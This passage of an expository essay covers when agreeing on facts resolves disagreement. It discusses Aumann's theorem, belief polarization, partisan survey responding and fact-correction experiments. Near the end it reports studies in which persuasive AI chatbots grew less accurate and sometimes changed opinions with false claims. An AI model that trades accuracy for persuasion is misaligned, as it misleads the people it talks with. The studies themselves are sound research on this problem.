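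### A disputed fact that people can reason about together

Now suppose that Ruth and Owen sit on a town council and are worried about a flood this winter. Ruth is 90 percent sure that the river embankment is cracked, and Owen thinks the chance is only 10 percent. But they agree that the probability of a flood is 0.7 if the embankment is cracked and 0.2 if it is sound. Each can work out the overall probability of a flood by weighting those two figures:

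- Ruth: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65
- Owen: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25

They disagree widely about both the fact and the forecast. They can still discuss which streets a flood would reach if the embankment is cracked, and they can see that they disagree only because they differ on whether it is. That question is a *crux* for both of them, meaning that its answer would change their conclusions. Once an engineer they both trust has inspected the embankment, they will agree on a forecast of either 0.7 or 0.2.

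This is a counterexample to a strong form of the necessity claim, because Ruth and Owen disagree productively about a forecast while disputing the fact it rests on. They do need other common ground, since they agree on what a crack would mean and accept the engineer as a judge. The vaccine case suggested a similar conclusion about Phillips's list of requirements.

The same arithmetic can also be used to judge whether a factual dispute is worth resolving. When people agree on the two conditional probabilities, the gap between their forecasts equals the gap between their beliefs about the fact multiplied by the difference the fact makes. Here that is (0.9 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.4. If a crack raised the chance of a flood only from 0.20 to 0.25, they would disagree just as much about the embankment, but their forecasts would differ by only 0.04.

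### Different beliefs and the same decision

The councillors may not have to agree on the forecast either. Suppose that flood barriers cost $1 million and would prevent $8 million of damage if the river floods. If the council cares only about the expected cost, it should buy them whenever

probability of a flood > cost of the barriers ÷ damage prevented

The threshold is 1/8, or 0.125. Ruth's 0.65 and Owen's 0.25 are above it, so they should both vote to buy. They would vote the same way after any inspection, since 0.2 is above the threshold too. If the barriers cost $4 million, however, the threshold would be 0.5. The vote would then depend on the embankment, with Ruth voting for the barriers and Owen against.

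People can also agree on every probability and still vote differently. Suppose the barriers cost $2 million and the engineer finds the embankment sound, so both councillors put the chance of a flood at 0.2. Owen counts only repair bills and values the damage at $8 million, which makes his threshold 0.25. Ruth thinks the distress of families driven from their homes matters as much as the repair bills, so she values the damage at $16 million and her threshold is 0.125. She votes to buy the barriers and he votes against. Further inspection won't help, because they now disagree about an evaluative premise.

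### Aumann's theorem

In all these examples, people differ partly because they started with different assumptions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, asked what happens if they start with the same ones and differ only in what they have since learned. His theorem has two conditions:

- The two people have a *common prior*, meaning that they would give every possibility the same probability if they had the same information.
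- Their posteriors for some event are *common knowledge*. Both know what the two posteriors are, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end.

If both conditions hold, the posteriors are equal, even if the two people base them on quite different information.

A common prior in Aumann's sense requires people to agree both on how likely the hypothesis is and on how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false. Ruth and Owen both began at 0.5 on the wage law, but they did not have a common prior because they disagreed about how likely the kiosks would be if the law had caused job losses.

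In the proof, we divide the possible states of the world into groups of states that Ruth cannot tell apart, and do the same for Owen. We then take the smallest set of states that they commonly know to include the true one. This set consists of whole groups of Ruth's. Her posterior must be the same in each of those groups, or it would not be common knowledge, so it is also the probability of the event in the set as a whole. By the same reasoning, Owen's posterior is the probability of the event in that set. Since they share a prior, their posteriors must be equal.

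### Announcing probabilities in turn

Common knowledge is hard to achieve, but people can reach it by talking. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) models two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their probabilities, each revising their own after hearing the other's.

An example with four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, illustrates the process. The event in question happens in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1, but nobody knows that. Ruth can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Owen can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or in {4}. Each knows what the other can distinguish.

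| Turn | Speaker | States the speaker considers possible | Announced probability | What the announcement makes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 1, 2 | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would have said 1/2 in any state |
| 2 | Owen | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | The state is not 4, or he would have said 1 |
| 3 | Ruth | 1, 2 | 1/2 | The state is not 3, or she would have said 0 |
| 4 | Owen | 1, 2 | 1/2 | They agree |

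Ruth answers 1/2 on turns 1 and 3, but Owen learns something only from her answer on turn 3. If the state had been 3, Ruth would at first have been unable to tell it from 4. Owen's answer on turn 2 would have ruled out 4, and she would then have known that the event had not happened. When she repeats 1/2 instead, Owen can eliminate state 3, even though neither of them has mentioned any evidence.

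Aumann had used the same four states to make a different point, that two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Before anyone speaks, Ruth can work out that Owen's posterior is 1/3, and Owen can work out that hers is 1/2. They still disagree because Owen has to allow for state 3, in which Ruth would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite. They also constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting figures for any chosen number of turns and then suddenly agree.

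The figure two people agree on may also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Ruth and Owen each see one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both will say 1/2 forever, though they could settle the question by showing each other the coins. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in theory, but in practice a bare number can be hard to interpret. Aumann imagined two people estimating the chance that a coin will land heads, one after tossing three heads and a tail, the other after a head and three tails. They announce 2/3 and 1/3. But someone who had tossed the coin only once and seen heads would also announce 2/3, so neither knows how much evidence is behind the other's figure. They would need more rounds of announcements to agree, but could agree at once if they listed their tosses.

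*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis 2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. For example, two people could both say 1/4 for several turns and then both jump to 3/4. The only exceptions are sequences in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. If a transcript shows neither person changing their estimate, an observer therefore cannot conclude from it that either is being unreasonable, or that neither is learning anything.

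Aumann considered whether his theorem counts against the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people must have a common prior. People who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", which might be evidence against that view. Aumann did not think this evidence was conclusive, because people who respect each other's intelligence may suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

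### Unlimited shared evidence

Fourteen years before Aumann's paper, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied the opposite situation, in which people have different priors but see the same endless stream of evidence. They proved that if neither person rules out anything the other considers possible, each can be certain that their forecasts of all the evidence still to come will grow arbitrarily close.

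QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this kind of convergence with a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. Before the first flip, a sceptic gives heads a probability of about 0.11 and an optimist about 0.89. After 600 flips, the sceptic's figure is about 0.64 and the optimist's about 0.65. A related theorem guarantees this convergence for a coin with one fixed bias. Their forecasts of long sequences of flips merge more slowly. After 600 flips, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event across all future flips has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

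The condition about possibility matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that the figure is 70 percent, no number of flips will change either mind. Nor will any evidence change the mind of a sceptic who gives no chance to scientists reporting their data honestly. When Nielsen and Stewart relaxed the condition slightly, they found that a rational person must expect either consensus or polarization in the long run, but cannot always be sure which.

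The theorem also assumes that people learn each piece of evidence for certain. *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger 2015) extends it to some cases in which the shared evidence is uncertain, though Nielsen and Stewart point out that disagreement can persist in others. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk 2023) does not assume that the forecasters agree on what is possible. It shows that either their forecasts converge or events discredit at least one forecaster, roughly in the sense that a gambler could make unlimited money by betting at that forecaster's odds.

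These results all concern forecasts of future evidence. People who argue about policy usually want to know something else, such as whether a law destroys jobs. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) proved in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about such questions. Their main example, applied to the wage dispute, works as follows.

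Suppose each new study reports either a job loss or no job loss, and the number of studies is unlimited. Ruth expects 75 percent of them to give the right answer, and Owen expects 76 percent. Each allows for an error of a quarter of a percentage point either way. Each also admits a tiny chance that the studies are worthless, in which case any result is as likely as any other. Ruth's prior probability that the law destroys jobs is 1/3, and Owen's is 2/3.

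Suppose that exactly 75 percent of the studies report a job loss. Ruth becomes nearly certain that the law destroys jobs. Owen had expected 76 percent if the law destroys jobs and 24 percent if it doesn't, so the result fits neither hypothesis. He concludes that the studies are worthless and goes back to 2/3. They agree perfectly about what future studies will report but remain about 1/3 apart on the law. With these priors, the gap would be at least about 1/3 whatever the studies showed. Even at the start, each is almost sure that only he or she will learn the truth.

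Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Owen's underlying behaviour is reasonable, although the example looks contrived because he abandons his model over a single percentage point. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country may take it as proof of a secret weapons programme. If they find residue everywhere, they will start to doubt their instruments instead.

They proved that, for any standard model in which people know how reliable the evidence is, some vanishingly small doubt about its reliability is enough to prevent agreement. The effect depends on the kind of doubt. If people's uncertainty about the evidence follows a normal distribution, in which large surprises are extremely improbable, they still reach agreement. Agreement can fail with "fat-tailed" distributions, in which large surprises are less improbable and are therefore weaker evidence about which hypothesis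 is true.

They also proved, more encouragingly, that when the doubt is small, people's beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. Nobody has infinite evidence, so this middle period may be the one that matters in practice. But the result does not help much with disagreement about minimum wages, because economists' doubts about one another's methods are not small. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that an economist who expects a negligible effect is more likely to judge a study unreliable if it finds a sizable one.

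### When the same evidence drives people apart

*Belief polarization* happens when two people who disagree see the same evidence and both become more confident of their original views. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not. Each group became more convinced of its original view. Many psychologists have regarded such behaviour as plainly irrational.

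Jern and colleagues worked out when polarization has to be a mistake, assuming that people agree on how all the relevant factors are connected and may differ only in their priors. It is a mistake if the evidence depends on the hypothesis alone, because people with the same likelihoods must then move in the same direction. If the evidence also depends on a third factor, they may rationally move apart. For example, a high cholesterol reading might be typical of one disease in patients with low blood sugar and of another in patients with high blood sugar. Two doctors who make different assumptions about a patient's blood sugar can see the same cholesterol reading and each become surer of a different diagnosis. Measuring the patient's blood sugar would bring their views back together.

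For the death penalty experiment, Jern and colleagues suggested that the third factor might be what experts believe. Alice thinks it 80 percent likely that executions deter crime, and 80 percent likely that most experts think otherwise. Bob thinks the reverse on both counts. Both assume that studies usually get the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but are as likely to go one way as the other when it is wrong, because researchers' biases distort them. One study on each side is therefore more likely if the experts are wrong. Alice, who believes that the experts deny deterrence, takes this as evidence that executions deter, while Bob takes it as evidence that they don't. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, Alice moves from 0.80 to about 0.88 and Bob from 0.20 to about 0.12.

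They claimed only that the results of the 1979 experiment could not rule out that the participants had reasoned like this. When they chose the probabilities in such models at random, between 5 and 12 percent of the trials produced polarization, so polarization does not depend on one peculiar choice of numbers.

They also ran their own experiment, in which they could control what people assumed. They showed 417 participants a chart of how common four fictitious diseases were, two in each of two classes, and asked which class a patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two conflicting test results. For some, one result pointed to a common disease in the class they already favoured and the other to a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would dismiss the result pointing to the rare disease as an error and grow more confident. Among participants who were also asked which test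 was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent grew more confident, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose test results named only the two classes. Among those who were not asked, the most common response was to become less confident, though more of them gained confidence than in the matching control group.

The experiment is evidence that people pay some attention to whether polarization is justified, but that many get it wrong. The diseases were fictitious, so no one had a reason to prefer either answer, unlike with the death penalty.

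This account also cannot justify polarization that people can predict in themselves. A Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Before the inspection, Ruth expects to move to 0.7 with a probability of 0.9 or to 0.2 with a probability of 0.1, and the average is 0.65, her current probability. So she cannot expect an inspection to make her more worried on average. But people can often predict which way their opinions will shift. A student may know that she will probably become more conservative if she moves to a conservative town. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that the main failing of most theories that portray polarization as rational is that they cannot account for such predictable shifts. Dorst still thinks that predictable polarization can be rational, but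 argues in *Rational Polarization* that defending it means giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions.

### Whether persistent disagreement is honest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) drew an uncomfortable conclusion from Aumann's theorem, using the example of John and Mary, who look out of different windows at a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If each considers the other a sincere observer who would believe the same things given the same information, Mary has no more reason than the friends at Elga's horse race to favour her own impression just because it is hers.

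Later work relaxed many of Aumann's assumptions. Two people need not be perfect Bayesians or entirely sure of each other's honesty. If they think there is a small chance that one of them lied or misheard, their estimates should differ only slightly. The common prior is the only assumption that cannot be dropped, and theorists have never agreed on whether rational people must share one. Some hold that only a difference in information can justify a difference in belief. Others think a prior is no more open to criticism than a taste.

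Cowen and Hanson sidestepped that dispute by asking whether people follow their own standards. They called a disagreement *dishonest* if it persists mainly because the people in it break rules of reasoning that they profess and apply to others. People readily criticise a judge who hears a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator who picks his own son for an award. Yet they tend to assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than most. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. If John and Mary each begin with such an assumption, they can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson tentatively concluded that most disagreements are dishonest in this sense. They were not accusing people of lying, since people usually deceive themselves as well.

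One reply is that a person may have good grounds for trusting her own judgment more, as Elga's Ann does when she thinks that Beth has been wrong about many related questions. Cowen and Hanson could answer that Beth has equally good grounds for trusting hers. But Ann and Beth differ in their whole moral outlook, so their disagreement need not come from self-flattery. Everyday complaints about bias also do not easily justify a general rule about priors. Someone may object to a judge hearing his own case because of the known conflict of interest, yet see nothing wrong with two disinterested judges weighing the same evidence differently.

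Another reply is that overconfidence is useful. Scientists who are too optimistic about their own projects may work harder on them and so advance knowledge, and several academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would risk paralysing self-doubt. Cowen and Hanson accepted that self-favouring beliefs can serve people's goals, but not that holding them is therefore a good way for an individual to find the truth.

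According to the later theorem about rational dialogues, two honest people with a common prior could produce almost any conversation, so a single conversation does not show dishonesty, though a regular pattern might. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary should not be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below three, because he should already have taken her opinion into account. In real arguments people usually can predict this, and Cowen and Hanson cite laboratory experiments in which they could too. This is good evidence that people do not reason as Aumann's theorem assumes, but weaker evidence of dishonesty, because John might also stick to a higher figure if he and Mary had different priors about cars.

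## Survey experiments: what changes when people accept the same facts

The formal models describe what ideal reasoners would do with an agreed fact. Political scientists run survey experiments to find out what ordinary people do. They give a fact to some respondents, chosen at random, and then ask everyone the same questions about policy. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers is probably an effect of being given the fact. Most of these experiments compare Democrats with Republicans, who often report different facts as well as different opinions.

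### Whether partisans believe what they report

In 1988 a large academic survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980, the year they elected Ronald Reagan. The rate had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent. More than 80 percent of strong Republicans said unemployment had got better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) suspected in *You Cannot be Serious* that many people use such questions to give their opinion of the president.

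They tested this in two national surveys, in 2004 and 2008, which about 2,100 people completed. They offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each correct answer to questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. A time limit made it harder to look up the answers. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers with errors that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage with errors that embarrassed it. Payment reduced the bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In 2008 another group received no money but read a message stressing that accurate answers mattered to the research. The message worked about as well as payment. Bias was 9.9 points with no encouragement, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message.

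Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, got similar results with a different measure, the average gap between the two parties' answers as a percentage of the answer scale. In their first experiment, correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, and the gap fell from 11.8 percent to 5.3 percent. In the second, paying people for correct answers reduced it from 14.5 percent to 5.8 percent. When people could also earn money by answering "don't know," they did so nearly half the time, and the gap fell to 2.8 percent.

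Political scientists call this *expressive responding*, which means giving answers more partisan than one's underlying view of the facts. A Democrat may know that unemployment fell under Reagan and say otherwise to criticise him. Or she may have no idea, and guess that it rose because she thinks Reagan was a bad president. In the second case she is neither lying nor reporting a settled false belief.

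The results give only limited support to the idea that partisans know the truth and hide it. The message about accuracy left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 33.5 percent compared with 33.2 percent, but people's mistakes favoured their own party less. Payment raised the share of correct answers by about four points across the two surveys by Prior and colleagues, but *Expressive Survey Responding*, by Malka and Adelman, reports that it did not make people more accurate in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues.

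Malka and Adelman object that both teams asked mostly about matters on which the parties differed only mildly. They also think some of the effect comes from how Bullock and colleagues' second experiment treated "don't know". Respondents who were paid for that answer were counted as neutral, but the unpaid group had to guess, and an honest guess may lean towards one's party. Paid respondents might also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

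Payment has had less effect on heated questions. When Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about topics such as illegal voting and the scientific consensus on climate change, the party gaps were usually between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by only about a third. It did not reduce the gaps in beliefs about COVID-19 at all. Another team found that paying people for accurate predictions of COVID-19 case numbers did not bring the parties closer either. The same team used phone location data to show that people in Republican-voting counties did less social distancing, as the parties' answers would suggest.

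Clear evidence shows that a few people do misreport. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at the inaugurations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump, without saying which was which, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

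The best overall estimate comes from Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 American studies covering 242 questions. He found that techniques for discouraging expressive responding reduce party bias by about 25 percent on average, as PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports. Graham found no sign that the strongest partisans respond this way most, as one would expect if people were mainly cheering for their side. Dolan (2025) describes another study by Graham, which suggests that Democrats' and Republicans' different views of the economy after Trump won in 2024 may have been sincere.

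Surveys exaggerate factual disagreement, but most of the measured gap remains when people have a reason to be accurate. The remaining gap may not reflect firm beliefs. In *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, Bullock and Lenz (2019) concluded that party gaps often do not reflect sincere, considered differences, and that it is hard to establish what they do reflect. A correction can easily replace a guess, but it may not settle an argument if the guess had little to do with the person's opinion.

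### The missing weapons in Iraq

American forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 did not find the weapons of mass destruction that the US government had given as a main reason for the war. For *Same facts, different interpretations* (2007), Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues surveyed the same students repeatedly as the war went on. Most students held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, whatever their party.

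According to Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler, in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, most of the students surveyed by Gaines and colleagues knew that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Democrats inferred that Saddam Hussein had not had any just before the invasion. Republicans inferred that he had moved or destroyed them, or that the searchers had not found them yet. Gaines and colleagues concluded that opinions about the war depended on these interpretations, not on the students' factual beliefs. Better-informed students were also better at finding interpretations that supported their party.

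The study is often used to show that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what follows, but that depends on what counts as a fact. The students agreed about whether anyone had found the weapons in Iraq. They disagreed about whether Iraq had them in early 2003, which is also a factual question, although a harder and more consequential one. Flynn and colleagues classify the Republicans' interpretation as a misperception because it conflicts with the best available evidence, including the official American report on the search in 2004. Economists disagree in much the same way when they accept California's employment records but dispute what the wage law did.

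Repeated surveys also cannot establish that the interpretations caused the opinions. People may support the war because they think Saddam moved the weapons, or they may think so because they already support the war. Gaines and colleagues describe interpretation as an opportunity to rationalise an existing opinion. To find out whether a fact changes opinions, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. Adam Berinsky did this with facts about the war's casualties and costs, and found no effect on whether people thought the war had been wise.

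### Supplying the missing fact

For *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues interviewed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone about welfare. They told one group of about 300 people six facts that experts thought basic to the debate, including the share of families on welfare and the average annual payment. To avoid sounding like teachers, the interviewers began each item by asking whether the person had heard it. A second group took a quiz on the same facts, and a control group got neither.

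Only 3 percent of people got more than half of the quiz's six questions right. About 90 percent of those who answered the question about welfare's share of the federal budget chose the wrong figure, when the correct one was about 1 percent. Most errors made welfare look bigger or more generous than it was. Yet the people who heard the correct figures were no less willing to cut welfare, or to limit it to two years, than people who had heard nothing.

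In a second experiment, the researchers asked college students what share of the budget went on welfare and what share *should* go on it. They then told some of the students the true share and immediately asked about welfare spending. This time the fact made students more favourable to spending. A student who had just said that 5 percent would be right, and then learned that the real figure was 1 percent, could hardly miss that spending was lower than they wanted. The researchers called this way of presenting a fact extraordinarily obtrusive, and some students may have simply given the answer they thought was expected. Still, the result suggests that people can hear a relevant number without connecting it to their opinion, and may need someone to point out the connection.

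Martin Gilens found effects with a smaller intervention in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001). In a national survey, people who learned how little of the federal budget went on foreign aid became more supportive of spending on it, and people who learned that crime had been falling became less keen to spend more on prisons. Later experiments have found similar effects for foreign aid, science and education spending. If someone wants to cut a programme because she thinks it takes up a fifth of the budget, learning that it takes up much less undermines her reason.

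A fact can change opinions without bringing the two sides closer together. *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024) describes an experiment in which both parties became more supportive of science funding after learning its share of the budget, but the gap between them stayed the same. A researcher who looked only at that gap would have missed the effect of the information.

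Correcting beliefs about immigration has changed attitudes less. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), reported seven survey experiments carried out over eleven years. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, and telling them the correct number made their estimates more accurate but had little effect on their attitudes to immigration. One explanation is that people object to what they think immigrants are like, or to the effects they think immigrants have on wages or culture, and that this worry leads them to overestimate the number. In another experiment, Republicans became more supportive of legal immigration when they learned about immigrants' characteristics as well as their number. But a Danish experiment that supplied both kinds of information did not change attitudes, so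 the kind of information people receive cannot fully explain whether their attitudes change.

Corrections of politicians produce the same split between belief and judgment. During the 2016 campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people journalists' fact-checks of claims Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), they reported that the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but didn't measurably change their opinions of him. A voter who prefers a candidate's policies on taxes and judges can accept that he was wrong about crime and still have good reason, given her own priorities, to vote for him.

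### A test on four issues

*Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2024) is the most direct test of whether shared facts bring the parties together. Its analysis plan was on public record before the data came in, though the published analysis departs from the plan in a few places. The survey recruited 2,253 American voters online in January 2022, and the 2,054 who passed a short arithmetic test went on to the experiment. One group received a correct figure on each of four issues before answering policy questions, while a control group answered the policy questions first.

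The study measured views on policy in two ways. Respondents gave their *ideals* as numbers, such as the share of the budget the government should spend on defence, and their *policy attitudes* as directions, such as whether defence spending should go up or down.

| Issue | Fact supplied | Party gap in ideals | Party gap in policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | The top tenth of households have 18 times the after-tax income of the bottom tenth | Narrowed | No clear change |
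| Immigration | Immigrants and their children make up 26 percent of the population | No clear change | No clear change |
| Climate | Climate scientists are more than 99 percent sure that humans are the main cause of climate change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Defence | Defence takes 11 percent of the federal budget | Narrowed | No clear change |

Learning the true level of defence spending brought the two parties' ideal levels closer together, but Democrats still wanted less spending and Republicans still wanted more. Both parties had overestimated the figure, Democrats by much more. After learning it, Democrats typically gave an ideal a little below 11 percent, and most Republicans gave one a little above it. People seem to have kept the direction they favoured and picked a new number to fit it. On this issue, the information also made people slightly more hostile to the other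 side, which nobody had predicted.

On climate change, respondents said how certain we must be that humans are responsible before the government takes expensive action. The median Republican in the control group said about 75 percent. Republicans who learned that scientists were more than 99 percent sure did not become more favourable to action, and many of them named a higher threshold. But the figure described how sure *scientists* were, and a Republican who distrusts climate scientists could accept it and remain unsure himself. The two sides would then still disagree about a fact and about whom to trust on it, so the obvious explanation, that Republicans raised their threshold to avoid supporting action, may be wrong.

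Democrats and Republicans already had a fairly accurate idea of the number of immigrants, so there was little to correct, but they disagreed about what the number should be. Typical voters in both parties thought the income gap between rich and poor was too large, but disagreed about whether the government should do something about it.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the sufficiency claim. First, informed respondents were not asked whether they believed the figures, because the question would have seemed odd straight after seeing them. Their acceptance is inferred from the change in their ideals, which is better evidence for defence than for climate. Second, with fewer than 700 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small narrowing of the gap in attitudes.

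A third group received no facts, but stated their own factual beliefs before they answered the policy questions. Democrats in this group, many of whom greatly overestimated defence spending, were more opposed to it than Democrats in the control group. So a factual belief may influence an opinion when someone has just thought about that belief, even on an issue where correcting it doesn't change the opinion. But the researchers had expected this effect on all four issues and found it only for defence.

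### Credit and blame

In four randomized experiments, summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Correct Facts Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning*, Martin Bisgaard gave people news about the economy and then asked who was responsible for its condition. Partisans generally updated their beliefs about the economy, even when the news was bad for their side. But as Malka and Adelman describe the results, partisans saw the government as less responsible when they had to accept that the economy had worsened under their own party or improved under the other party.

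This is stronger evidence than the Iraq surveys because Bisgaard randomly assigned the news participants received. If people had a fixed view of how much governments control the economy, that view should not depend on whether the news makes their party look good. Bisgaard also ran the experiments in more than one country and let some participants explain the economy in their own words, so their answers were not limited to excuses he had listed.

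Any single answer could still be reasonable. Nobody knows exactly how much a government contributes to a year's growth, and a person who blames a recession on world markets may be right. The bias shows up only in the comparison between groups. This pattern gives two people arguing about a recession reason to ask themselves whether they would have given the government as much credit or blame if the other party had been in power.

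Blame is one of several ways people reconcile an unwelcome fact with their existing views. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood paid people to read a table of evidence about a policy correctly. Payment increased correct readings of unwelcome evidence by about five percentage points on average, but people who acknowledged what the table showed then questioned whether the evidence was credible. Malka and Adelman conclude that many factual beliefs are interchangeable justifications for a fixed loyalty, so a partisan can switch to another when one becomes hard to defend. Gilens's results suggest that not every factual belief is only a justification, since learning the true cost of foreign aid changed some people's minds about it.

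### Why a policy view can survive a corrected belief

Someone who accepts a new figure and keeps her opinion may be reasoning well. Suppose a supporter of California's wage law would oppose it only if it eliminated more than 5 percent of fast-food jobs. She assumed it had eliminated none, then learns that it eliminated 3 percent. She should change her belief and keep her opinion, just as the two councillors could disagree widely about the chance of a flood and both vote for cheap barriers. If an experiment reports only the average opinion, readers cannot distinguish her from someone who would support the law however many jobs it eliminated.

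That second person never based their view on the job figures. Kuklinski and colleagues thought this was common, because people who don't know a fact tend to guess one that suits their attitude. A man who dislikes welfare, for example, assumes that it is very expensive. Telling him the true cost corrects that assumption but doesn't address the dislike that led to it. Researchers can test whether a fact is a crux by asking people beforehand what figure would change their minds, and then giving them a figure beyond it. The climate questions came close, but they compared the thresholds of different people, so they can't show that any one person shifted his own. Researchers can also give people different true figures, such as the lowest and highest credible estimates of the job loss. If the loss matters to them, those who see the larger estimate should like the law less.

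Others treat the fact as a reason only if they also hold a particular belief about who or what is responsible. A fall in fast-food jobs counts against the wage law only if the law caused it. Asking people afterwards whom they blame is not enough to show that blame kept their opinion from changing, since they may have made up the explanation to justify an opinion they would have kept anyway. A better design would randomly vary both whether people learn about the fall in jobs and whether they see good evidence that the law caused it. If opinions change only among people who get both, the others lacked the belief that the law was responsible. The same test would detect people like the pair who interpreted the news about ordering kiosks in opposite ways.

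People who accept the same fact and interpret it alike can still disagree because their values differ. To isolate those values, a researcher can ask people to suppose that the law raises pay by 7 percent for those who keep their jobs, eliminates 3 percent of the jobs, and changes nothing else. Two people who still disagree are likely to differ in how they weigh pay against jobs. By varying both numbers, the researcher could estimate how much extra pay each side would want in exchange for a given loss of jobs. The answers would be hypothetical, though, and some people will not really accept the stipulation; an opponent convinced that the law closes restaurants may still answer as if it does.

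What an argument can achieve depends on which explanation applies. If people never based their view of the law on the job figures, looking them up together won't change that view. If the two sides discover that they differ over the cause or over values, the disagreement has been productive even though neither side changed its opinion. Survey experiments would miss this because they normally record only the opinion.

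### Longer exchanges with AI systems

Most of these treatments consist of a sentence or two. The respondent cannot object or ask for a source, and the researchers choose one fact for everybody, whatever each person's reasons for their view. With AI chatbots, researchers can now drop both restrictions in experiments with thousands of people.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. A chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found one misleading and none false. In a 2025 follow-up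 study, the conversations no longer reduced belief when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

This result counts against the idea that facts can't change the minds of people with firm and unusual beliefs. It also fits the second welfare experiment, since in both cases the information directly addressed the person's own stated view. But a conspiracy theory is itself a factual claim, so the experiment shows that people can be argued out of a false belief, which many of the shorter corrections had also achieved. It provides less evidence about whether their politics would change as a result.

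Two large studies from 2025 measured political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The models were most persuasive when their replies were dense with information. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than political advertisements typically do, and these chatbots also relied mainly on facts and evidence.

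These results show that political opinions respond more to factual argument than the older welfare and immigration experiments suggested. A single statistic was probably a weak test. But the results do not show that *agreeing on the facts* changes opinions. Each chatbot argued for one side and chose its claims accordingly. Many of those claims were about causes and likely consequences, and some were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so people sometimes changed their opinions because they had accepted a false claim.

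A person who hears ten points for a policy and none against it may well move towards it, but she might move back if an opponent chose the next ten. A fairer test of the sufficiency claim would let supporters and opponents of a policy choose the facts together, check that both sides accept them, and then measure whether their opinions converge or whether they can at least say why they don't. It would also let them answer each other, as people do when they discuss politics face to face. In all the experiments described here, respondents answered a questionnaire or talked to a chatbot, so there was no second person whose opinion could also change.

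## Expert teams given the same data

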